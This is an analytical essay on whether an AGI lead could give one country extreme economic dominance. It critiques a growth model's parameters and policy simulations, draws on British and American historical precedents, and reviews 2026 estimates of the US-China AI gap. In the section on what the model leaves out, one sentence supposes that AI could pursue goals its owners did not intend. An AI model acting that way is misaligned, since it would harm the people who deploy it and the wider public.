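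Sytsma uses the hundredfold gap as a marker of extreme dominance, and a somewhat higher or lower threshold would give similar results. Two blocs that started level would reach that gap in 20 years if the leader grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If their populations were equal, the leader would then have 99% of their combined output, the share that Davidson discusses. If it spent a tenth of its output on hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's entire output.

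Of the 2,024 runs that reached this mark, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, meaning that AI progress was self-reinforcing. Another 80 reached it through hardware reinvestment, and only two through the flywheel alone. Given the ranges that Sytsma used, about 86% of draws with a negative λx should satisfy the flywheel condition. But a leader that deploys AI this quickly usually runs short of hardware, and the condition for scarce hardware is harder to meet.

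The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's summary. The fastest runs reached that gap in about three years.

### What the follower could do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent the extreme outcome by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, restarted them from that earlier point, and tried two policy packages.

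"Full-stack denial" slows the leader's AI research and hardware construction, for instance by restricting its access to advanced chips and other supplies. This assumes that the follower controls something the leader needs. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards, government purchasing rules and limits on platform access. Its medium version cuts ρ by 20% and β by 10%, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both policies, each change is half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version.

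| Policy | Extreme outcome avoided, with an intelligence explosion | Extreme outcome avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

The equations help explain why containment has so little effect. Almost all the runs without an explosion depended on hardware reinvestment, and neither ρ nor λz appears in the condition for that loop. Containment weakens the loop only through its small cut in β. Denial cuts both β and μ and makes the gaps close faster. In the flywheel case with scarce hardware, strong denial lowers the left side of the condition from 0.09 to 0.044 and raises the right side from 0.02 to 0.042, so the lead still grows, but extremely slowly.

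Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is hard to stop once the gap is large. But even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06 in his model, while the positive values in his range average 0.25. In most explosion runs, progress therefore stays self-reinforcing after the follower acts. A policy that lowered λx much more might work far better, and nobody knows how much real restrictions would lower it. The model also leaves out how denial would hurt the follower and how the leader might retaliate.

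His other conclusion is that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the explosion runs fairly well, where strong denial worked about 25% of the time if it began early and 11.5% if it began at a fivefold gap. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well at a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

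The results without an explosion come from only about 80 runs, so a single run changes the percentages by more than one point. The 20-year limit also makes the policies look more effective, because a run counts as a success even if the leader reaches a hundredfold gap in year 21. Even without the policies, half of these runs took more than 14.5 years to reach that gap, so a delay of about five and a half years would be enough to count as a success. Still, most of the successes stayed well below the threshold. Under strong denial, the gap was below fiftyfold at year 20 in 85.5% of the runs.

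### How much depends on the ranges

About half of all runs reached a hundredfold gap, but this reflects the range that Sytsma chose for λx, from −0.30 to 0.50. Values in that range are positive 62.5% of the time, and within his ranges a positive λx always makes the lead grow, so his choice guaranteed a growing lead in more than 60% of the runs.

The gap reached a hundredfold in 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx, but in only about 5% of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative λx. More than half of the runs with a negative λx converged. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a 10% chance and accepted all the other ranges would expect about 13% of runs to reach a hundredfold gap, instead of 51%.

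The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. It starts from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which estimates that better software doubles the efficiency of AI about every six months, a growth rate of roughly 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automating AI research would make this progress four times as fast, adding three times the current rate. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can:

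0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

If the leader kept only a tenth of the speed-up, the limit would be 0.21.

This calculation has another problem. It gives the difference between the two blocs' growth rates, which would widen the logarithmic gap by a constant 0.53 a year, as φ does. The model instead uses 0.53 as λ in the term λx, so the gap x widens faster as it grows. The two rates are equal when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the leader in the model pulls away faster than the calculation justifies.

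It is also unclear whether software progress would reinforce itself. Forethought thinks it plausibly would, because AI software seems to have improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. But automated researchers would need computing power for experiments, and training a new model can take months. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, empirical work on this question has so far relied on flawed data and models.

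In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's estimates make self-reinforcing progress more plausible, but they don't show that λx is positive. If followers have AI that speeds up their research just as much, or can quickly copy the results, the gap need not widen.

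Followers may copy faster than Sytsma assumes. Even at his fastest rate, −0.30, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development and assumes that copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month, which would halve it in under seven months. Gan chose this illustrative rate so that a follower six months behind would take a year to catch a leader that had stopped.

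In Sytsma's terms, Gan's rate is a λx of about −1.28. At that value, the flywheel's lead would still grow if hardware were plentiful (0.81 against 0.26) but would fade if hardware were scarce (0.09 against 0.13). However, Gan's rate covers only copying, and Gan separately assumes that AI makes research ten times as productive by the time it surpasses human scientists in every field. Sytsma has to combine both effects in one number that stays constant for 20 years.

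The ranges don't all favour the leader. Sytsma's largest head start gives it about seven times the follower's hardware, whereas the United States already has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

A growing lead can still be small. In 28% of all runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold gap by year 20. The leader's income in these runs averaged only 1.3 times the follower's, which would hardly be enough to dictate terms to the other bloc.

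### What the model leaves out

In an appendix, Sytsma drops the assumption that AI can replace human labour completely, and finds that decisive advantages remain possible. Deployment has a weaker effect on output while production still depends on people, but the effect returns to full strength as AI does more of the work. This recovery happens only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour, is above 1. If σ is below 1, as in Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model, the effect weakens as AI does more. In Sytsma's formula with a σ of 0.5, once AI supplies nine times as much labour as people, a further 10% increase in AI labour raises total effective labour by only about 1%. The flywheel and the hardware loop would then be much weaker. An intelligence explosion could still widen the gap between the blocs, because better technology in this model also makes people more productive.

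Catching up might also become easier as the gap grows, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that this would make divergence less common. In runs that still diverged, the gap would eventually level off at some very large size instead of growing without limit.

The model has no trade in goods or services. Sytsma includes copying and imitation in λx and λz but doesn't model how they happen, whether through sales, foreign investment or people changing jobs. The effect of adding trade is hard to predict. A follower that bought the leader's AI products would be richer, but might have less reason to develop its own. The model would not show this dependence because it measures only income.

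Sytsma also gives the leader a head start in technology, deployment and hardware together. In reality, one country might have the best models while another is better at deploying AI. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China and shows a similar pattern. In the simulation, the United States keeps a stable lead when AI works as an assistant to people, because of its computing infrastructure and more mature technology. But China could narrow the gap in output over time, and under some conditions overtake the United States, by using more AI agents and improving them quickly.

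The model also leaves out alignment failure. If AI pursued goals its owners didn't intend, it could destroy the leader's advantage or harm both blocs. A leader that slowed deployment to avoid this would get less from the flywheel.

Finally, the model has no third countries, and governments and other institutions don't adapt as the gap grows. Suppose the leader produces 50% of world output, the follower 10% and all other countries 40%. The leader is then five times as large as the follower, the ratio at which Sytsma's interventions begin. But if all the other countries joined the follower, the two sides would be the same size.

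## What earlier technological leads show

Sytsma had to guess how quickly a follower would catch up with an AGI leader. For earlier technological leaders, economic historians have estimated how far ahead they got and how long they stayed ahead. Nineteenth-century Britain and the United States after 1945 each led the world in technology and did much to shape its economic rules. Japan, South Korea and China show how followers catch up.

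### Britain's lead and the attempt to protect it

The most widely used long-run figures come from the economist Angus Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001). The table gives three countries' shares of world output. The early figures rest on indirect evidence, such as crop yields and the size of towns.

| Year | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 22.3% |
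| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8% | 32.9% |
| 1870 | 9.1% | 8.9% | 17.2% |
| 1913 | 8.3% | 19.1% | 8.9% |
| 1950 | 6.5% | 27.3% | 4.5% |
| 1973 | 4.2% | 22.0% | 4.6% |
| 1998 | 3.3% | 21.9% | 11.5% |

Britain produced less than a tenth of world output in each of these years. Its lead was much larger in manufacturing. Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, puts Britain's share of world industrial production at 1.9% in 1750, 22.9% in 1880 and 13.6% in 1913, when the American share was 32%.

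Parliament tried to keep the new technology at home by banning skilled artisans from emigrating. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unstable Diffusion* describes its increasingly strict bans on exporting textile tools, designs and machines. About 1,000 British artisans still moved to France during the eighteenth century. Macmillan's textbook *A History of Western Society* gives the example of William Cockerill, a Lancashire carpenter whose family went on to build machines in what is now Belgium. The historian Frank Garmon recounts how an English cloth manufacturer toured an early American mill and found that its owners had made all the machinery on site, from models brought over from England and Scotland.

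In 1824 Parliament lifted the ban on emigration, which let machine builders leave Britain legally, but it kept the ban on exporting machinery until 1843. In an 1826 debate, recorded in UK Parliament's *Exportation of machinery*, one speaker complained that the most skilful machine makers were leaving day after day to supply foreign customers from abroad. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a study of the Board of Trade's records, finds that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce.

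The smuggling of machinery out of Britain is only weak evidence that controls on AI chips would fail. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could even buy insurance, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*. But many foreign firms today obey American export rules because they fear the penalties.

Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* points out that foreign buyers often needed experienced engineers as well as a machine or drawing to copy. AI may be easier to copy, because a frontier model is a file. A stolen one works as well for the thief as for its owner if the thief has the chips to run it, but training a better one still takes expertise.

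Even so, Britain kept its lead for a long time after the technology had leaked. Its share of world industrial production more than doubled between 1830 and 1880. Over the same period, the share of the rest of Western Europe rose from 18% to 30% and that of the United States from 2.5% to 15%, while the combined share of China and India fell from 47% to 15%. The technology therefore spread mainly to countries that already had capital, skilled workers and governments that could protect new industries. India's colonial government did not give Indian weavers the protection that American and German manufacturers had.

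Some advantages lasted even after knowledge of the machines had spread. Lancashire had about 46% of the world's cotton spindles in both 1850 and 1903, although by 1903 its wages were about six times those in Japan. Crafts attributes this to the region's dense cluster of suppliers, skilled workers and merchants. Countries could also overtake Britain by means other than copying. Broadberry, in *British Economic Growth and Development*, attributes much of the later success of the United States and Germany to workers leaving agriculture.

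### What Britain could impose

Britain played a large part in setting the rules of nineteenth-century trade and finance, but the size of its economy can't explain why. On Maddison's figures, China's economy was six times the size of Britain's in 1820 and still almost twice its size in 1870, yet in 1842 Britain forced China to open five ports and give up Hong Kong. Technology mattered for its military use, because steam-powered gunboats helped Britain win the war that led to these concessions.

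Britain's influence over money had more to do with finance and consent. Many countries chose to adopt the gold standard in the 1870s, partly because it made borrowing in London easier. It was a de facto order, since no treaty required anyone to join. Crafts traces London's rise to British commercial success and to the damage the Napoleonic wars did to rival centres. London then stayed ahead because the largest financial centre has the best information.

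Trade policy shows the limits of British power. Britain wanted other countries to adopt free trade, but the two that overtook it protected their own markets. The United States kept high tariffs for most of the century, and Germany raised its tariffs in 1879.

### Where the 70% projection comes from

Davidson bases his estimate that the United States could reach about 70% of world output on Britain's eightfold rise. According to a footnote to the Forethought post, he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, not the American share of 25%, which would come to an impossible 200%. The ratio is now 1:3. If American output grows eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio becomes 8:3, and the American share becomes 8/11, or about 73% (the footnote says 72%).

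That arithmetic is correct, but the eightfold figure compares 1500 with 1900, and much of the rise came before the Industrial Revolution. The next table, calculated from Maddison's figures, shows how much Britain's output grew relative to the rest of the world's by 1870 and what the same relative growth would do for the United States.

| Starting year | Britain's relative growth by 1870 | Resulting American share |
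|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 8.7 times | 74% |
| 1700 | 3.4 times | 53% |
| 1820 | 1.8 times | 38% |

If we measure Britain's rise from 1700, which is still generous, a comparable rise would take the United States barely past the 50% that Davidson thinks a country needs to outgrow everyone else. About half of Britain's rise after 1700 came from its population growing faster than the world's. AGI might have a similar effect by adding workers, and it might be much more powerful than steam. But Britain's experience gives little reason to prefer 70% to 40% or 90%.

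### The United States after 1945

In 1950, the United States produced 27% of world output, three times Britain's share in 1870, partly because the Second World War had wrecked much of European and Japanese industry while American factories expanded.

Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 to agree on rules for international money. Under these rules, governments fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States fixed the dollar to gold at $35 an ounce. The conference also created the International Monetary Fund (IMF), to lend to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank.

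The main alternative came from John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain. He wanted a clearing union that would give countries with trade deficits large overdrafts and pressure countries with surpluses to adjust too. The United States, which expected to have the largest surplus, rejected the idea. The final agreement was much closer to the plan of Harry Dexter White, a US Treasury official. It created a smaller fund, in which the United States had enough votes to block amendments.

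Britain accepted American terms largely because it needed American money. In 1946 it borrowed $3.75 billion from Washington on the condition that it soon let holders of sterling exchange it freely for dollars. Britain made sterling convertible in July 1947, but lost reserves so quickly that it had to suspend convertibility after five weeks. The United States' power to make an ally accept the rule wasn't enough to make the rule work. Washington became more patient, and from 1948 gave Western Europe about $13 billion in Marshall aid. Most Western European currencies didn't become convertible until the end of 1958.

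Other governments had their own reasons to accept the Bretton Woods rules, which let them restrict capital flows, change their exchange rates when their trade was badly out of balance, and borrow from the IMF. Many also wanted American military protection and access to American customers.

The Soviet Union sent delegates to Bretton Woods but never ratified the agreement. The United States had by far the largest economy and, until 1949, the only nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet bloc stayed out of the system. In a comment on the Forethought post, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argues that today the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replies that a country with a massive economic lead would probably also develop the technology to disable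 its rivals' nuclear forces.

An economic lead was not enough for the United States to write the rules earlier. American output passed Britain's soon after 1870 and was more than twice as large by 1913, but London remained the centre of the monetary system until the First World War. The Bretton Woods conference came about 70 years after the American economy overtook Britain's. In that time, two wars turned Britain from a creditor into a debtor, and American politicians decided to take on a role they had declined in the 1920s.

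### How quickly followers caught up

Maddison's figures for output per person, given here as a percentage of the American level, show how much the speed of catching up varied.

| Country | 1950 | 1973 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 20% | 69% | 75% |
| South Korea | 8% | 17% | 44% |
| China | 5% | 5% | 11% |

Between 1950 and 1973, Japan's output per person grew 8% a year, compared with 2.5% in the United States. Japan's growth then slowed as it ran out of things to copy. Its output per person was 75% of the American level in 2011, the same as in 1998, according to an economics textbook from Macmillan.

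China had no such period of rapid catching up in the 1950s and 1960s, although much of the same technology existed. It began to gain on the United States only after its market reforms started in 1978. Because China has about four times as many people, its economy came to rival America's in size long before its workers were as productive as American ones. In 2025, its output was 64% of American output at market exchange rates.

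On Sytsma's logarithmic scale, Japan's income gap halved about every 11 years between 1950 and 1973. Between 1973 and 1998, South Korea's halved about every 22 years and China's about every 54. The deployment gap would halve in less than eight years even at the slowest rate Sytsma uses. The comparison is rough because income also depends on schools, factories and government, but it suggests that whole economies catch up far more slowly than engineers can copy a product.

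Japan took 23 years to go from a fifth of the American level to about two thirds. In that time, an economy that doubled every year would grow to about eight million times its original size. The postwar cases are therefore reassuring only if copying speeds up as growth does.

Sytsma includes American dominance in semiconductors among the leads that eroded. American engineers at Bell Labs invented the transistor, and an antitrust settlement later opened the lab's patents to other firms. By the mid-1980s, Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips. Yet in 1986 the United States persuaded Japan to sign an agreement that restrained cheap chip exports and promised foreign firms more access to the Japanese market. A year later, it accused Japan of breaking the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Despite its lead in these chips, Japan still depended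 on American customers and troops.

### Does an order need a leader?

In political science, hegemonic stability theory holds that an open world economy needs one dominant state. Charles Kindleberger laid the groundwork in *The World in Depression* (1973), arguing that the Great Depression lasted so long because no country kept its market open to other countries' goods or lent freely in the crisis. Britain was no longer able to, and the United States was able but unwilling. In his account, the leading state provides a service that benefits every country, including those that contribute little to it.

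Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) argues that the winner of a great war sets rules that suit its own interests, but defending those rules becomes more expensive and the winner's technology spreads to rivals. Eventually, a rival becomes strong enough to demand different rules, and this has usually led to another war.

Kindleberger's work suggests that a state with AGI might be able to run the world economy but unwilling to do so, like the United States in the 1920s. On Gilpin's account, the spread of technology helps bring down dominant states, so a leader that could stop its technology from spreading might stay in charge much longer than any before it.

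Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that an order can outlive the dominance of the state that created it. Institutions such as the IMF help governments learn what others are doing, make agreements easier to reach, and give members a reputation to lose if they cheat. Creating such institutions may take a dominant state, but maintaining them is easier, so other countries may keep them even after that state weakens.

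The 1970s offer some support for this. President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 and the system of fixed exchange rates had collapsed by 1973, but the IMF survived and governments kept negotiating lower tariffs. However, this wasn't a very demanding test, since the United States still produced 22% of world output in 1973 and its share was almost the same 25 years later. If Keohane is right, though, a state with AGI might need only a temporary lead to shape the rules for a long time, provided other countries found them useful enough to keep.

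### Inventing and adopting

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as people assume. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, across many industries over several decades. He rejects the common view that they rise by dominating new industries and collecting the profits. Spreading a technology this way depends more on having many ordinary engineers who can put it to work than on having a few brilliant inventors.

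In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised parts more widely through its factories and became the leading economy. A century later, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but the United States was better at spreading computing through the rest of its economy.

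The history of steam power also fits Ding's argument. Crafts estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Its largest contribution, 0.41 points a year, came between 1850 and 1870, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. A country that got steam engines 20 years after Britain would have missed very little of the benefit.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre reach a similar conclusion about AI. They describe five races between the United States and China, only one of which is the race to AGI. The United States may be slightly ahead in that race, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has factories that run around the clock without workers.

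AGI could weaken Ding's argument by supplying the skills needed for its own adoption. A factory owner who wanted electric motors had to find people who understood them, whereas AGI could plan its own installation and tell the staff what to do. Shortages of chips and electricity would then slow adoption more than a shortage of engineers. Ding's theory also allows for dominance, but it implies that the dominant state could be the one that used AGI most widely, even if another state had developed it first.

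### A technology that does research

Earlier technologies helped to improve themselves to some extent. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers use computers to design better chips. But people still did the research, and a follower could train or hire researchers about as able as the leader's. If AGI did the research instead, a lead might reinforce itself, as in Sytsma's runs with a positive λx.

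The British, American and Japanese cases offer some guidance on how leads fade when progress does not reinforce itself in this way. They can't show how often progress would reinforce itself, or how fast a follower could copy a leader whose technology was improving itself.

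## How large today's lead is and how fast it spreads

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Epoch's data end in December 2025, but some later work still relies on the average. For example, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) designs a treaty for a world in which the United States leads China by about seven months.

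### Measuring a lead in months

Researchers measure the lag by giving many models the same tests and estimating how capable each one is. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached the same level.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), did this in the spring for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

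Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the test results, then converts θ to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

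DeepSeek's own results suggest a lag of only two months. Much of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. On problems from a school mathematics tournament, V4 scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Two strong models can both score high on an easy test even if one is much better, and developers can train on public questions. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, though it is part of the US government, one of the two governments in the race.

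The same problem affects estimates that put China almost level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap has almost closed, with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. But CAISI put V4 eight months behind overall even though it trailed by only three percentage points in mathematics.

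Other estimates cover different models and skills. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open-weight models from any country with closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newer Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only skills such as hacking. Three further estimates are informed judgements from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University (quoted in China Daily), and the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

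| Date in 2026 | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| May | Edwards and Emberson | Open and closed models | 4 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | 6 months |
| July | UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| July | Interconnects | Kimi K3 and American models | 3–5 months |
| October | Zhang, in China Daily | Chinese and American models | 2–3 months |
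| November | Wang, in Freedom Frequency | Chinese and American models | 6–9 months |

These figures don't form a trend, because the lag is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out and then grows by a month every month until the next one. The lag also depends on the method, and the same data can give four months or nearly seven. The four-month lag of open models corresponds to an average gap of eight points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points is nearly seven months of progress.

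All these comparisons are also limited to models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold back stronger models than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger.

### Compute, money and people

The United States has a much larger lead in compute. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the country had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (the computing power of large groups of AI chips) and China had 15%, a ratio of five to one. Wang puts the ratio at seven to one in November 2026, and Parrack put it at nine to one in October. The estimates may not count the same chips, so they are only weak evidence that the ratio has risen.

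Parrack argues that compute matters more as AI improves, because more compute can run more automated researchers and more AI workers across the economy. A follower with equally good models but a ninth of the compute could run only about a ninth as many of them. One objection is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If three companies split the American compute equally, each would have only three times as much as the Chinese pool.

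American companies also have far more private money. *AI's Economic Winners* (Patterson, 2026) puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain. The American figure has since risen to $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's index (Caixin Global, 2026). These figures leave out spending by the Chinese government, an estimated $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology.

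Revenue is starting to pay for more of the American spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. More revenue buys more compute, which is the hardware loop in Sytsma's model. But investors have also supplied much of the money, so the figures don't show how strong the loop is.

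China does better on research staff. About 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, and Patterson notes that the ratio could reach two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. Many of China's best researchers still move to the United States, which Wang attributes to higher pay and more compute. If AI takes over much of the research, a shortage of researchers will matter less and a shortage of chips will matter more.

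Other countries are far behind both. Segal counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls seem to have limited the amount of AI that China can run more than the quality of its best models.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. Its total output of compute will be about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). That fraction doesn't measure China's compute against that of the United States, because Nvidia sells its chips around the world and China has other chipmakers. Somala and Bye expect Huawei's technology to improve substantially by 2030, but think the company is unlikely to catch up because export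 controls block its most important ways of expanding.

Chinese companies have found ways around the shortage. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that smuggling networks have brought them restricted Nvidia chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) reports that within weeks of its release in June 2026, the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips often need different software, so developers spend extra time adapting their models.

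Nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls. American companies would probably have more compute anyway because they have more money to spend. A company can produce a competitive model with only enough chips for one training run, but a country needs vast numbers of chips to use AI throughout its economy. The controls could therefore slow China's economic growth even if they don't stop its best models.

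### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's answers to a large number of questions. Axios reports that Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including Kimi K3's maker Moonshot, of doing this with millions of exchanges.

A distilled model may do well on familiar kinds of questions but worse on unfamiliar, difficult work. Kimi K3 fits this pattern. It came close to the best American models on general tests, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than recent frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation might be the reason.

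The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, is less sure that distillation made much difference. K3 is very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and its size might explain most of its performance. Its preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the earlier trend for Chinese models.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and other routes. They want to know what would happen if American companies slowed down. If most of the capability is homegrown, Chinese companies would keep advancing and soon catch up. If most of it is American, they would run short of things to copy.

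A follower that depends on distillation can stay close to the leader but can't overtake it that way. The leading country could widen the gap by restricting access to its models, but it would lose sales and have to police a very large number of users, since a distiller's questions can look much like any other customer's.

### Is the lead widening?

The newest scores suggest that the American lead widened in late 2026. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model was four points behind the best American one in January and 18 points behind in December, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). American companies held all top ten places. Some of the change comes from the index, which now gives more weight to private questions and to long tasks that a model carries out alone. But the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as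 the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

That month followed a burst of American releases, so a strong Chinese release could reverse part of the change. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would still be within the range Epoch found for 2023 to 2025.

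Evidence from inside American companies suggests that progress is speeding up. In November, METR used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a checkable answer, and much ordinary work has neither. Staff surveys are a poor guide to the pace of progress. In May, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on one in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find such effects hard to judge.

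METR also analysed pretraining loss figures that OpenAI published on 22 November. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the compute and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean AI is becoming useful seven times faster.

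No comparable figures for a Chinese developer seem to be public. Without them, nobody can tell whether Chinese research is speeding up as well.

If American progress has accelerated, a steady lag in months means a widening gap in capability. At 14 points a year, a seven-month lag equals about eight points on Epoch's index. If the pace doubled and the lag stayed the same, the gap would be about 16 points.

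In cyber skills, open models may have narrowed their lag in months without getting closer to closed models in what they can do. UK AISI found that the lag shrank from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months. But UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* revised its estimate of how long frontier models take to double the length of the tasks they can complete, from eight months to 4.7. Combining the older figures implies that the best closed models could complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as the best open models could. The newer figures give 1.8 to 2.8 times. The comparison is rough because the two doubling times cover overlapping periods.

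### Economic effects so far

The United States leads in AI development but not in adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States, which ranked 24th. These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, so they are a poor measure of how much work it does.

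About a quarter of American businesses, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies report any effect on operating profit, and that share is flat. Studies of particular uses find productivity gains of 14–50%, according to Caixin Global's report on Stanford's index, but these gains do not yet show clearly in national figures.

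Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. If the United States started with a quarter of world output and nobody else gained anything, an extra 0.6% would raise its share to only 25.1%. Other countries did gain, because most of the construction money is spent on imports. Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips, earn income from the American boom before anyone knows whether the data centres will pay for themselves.

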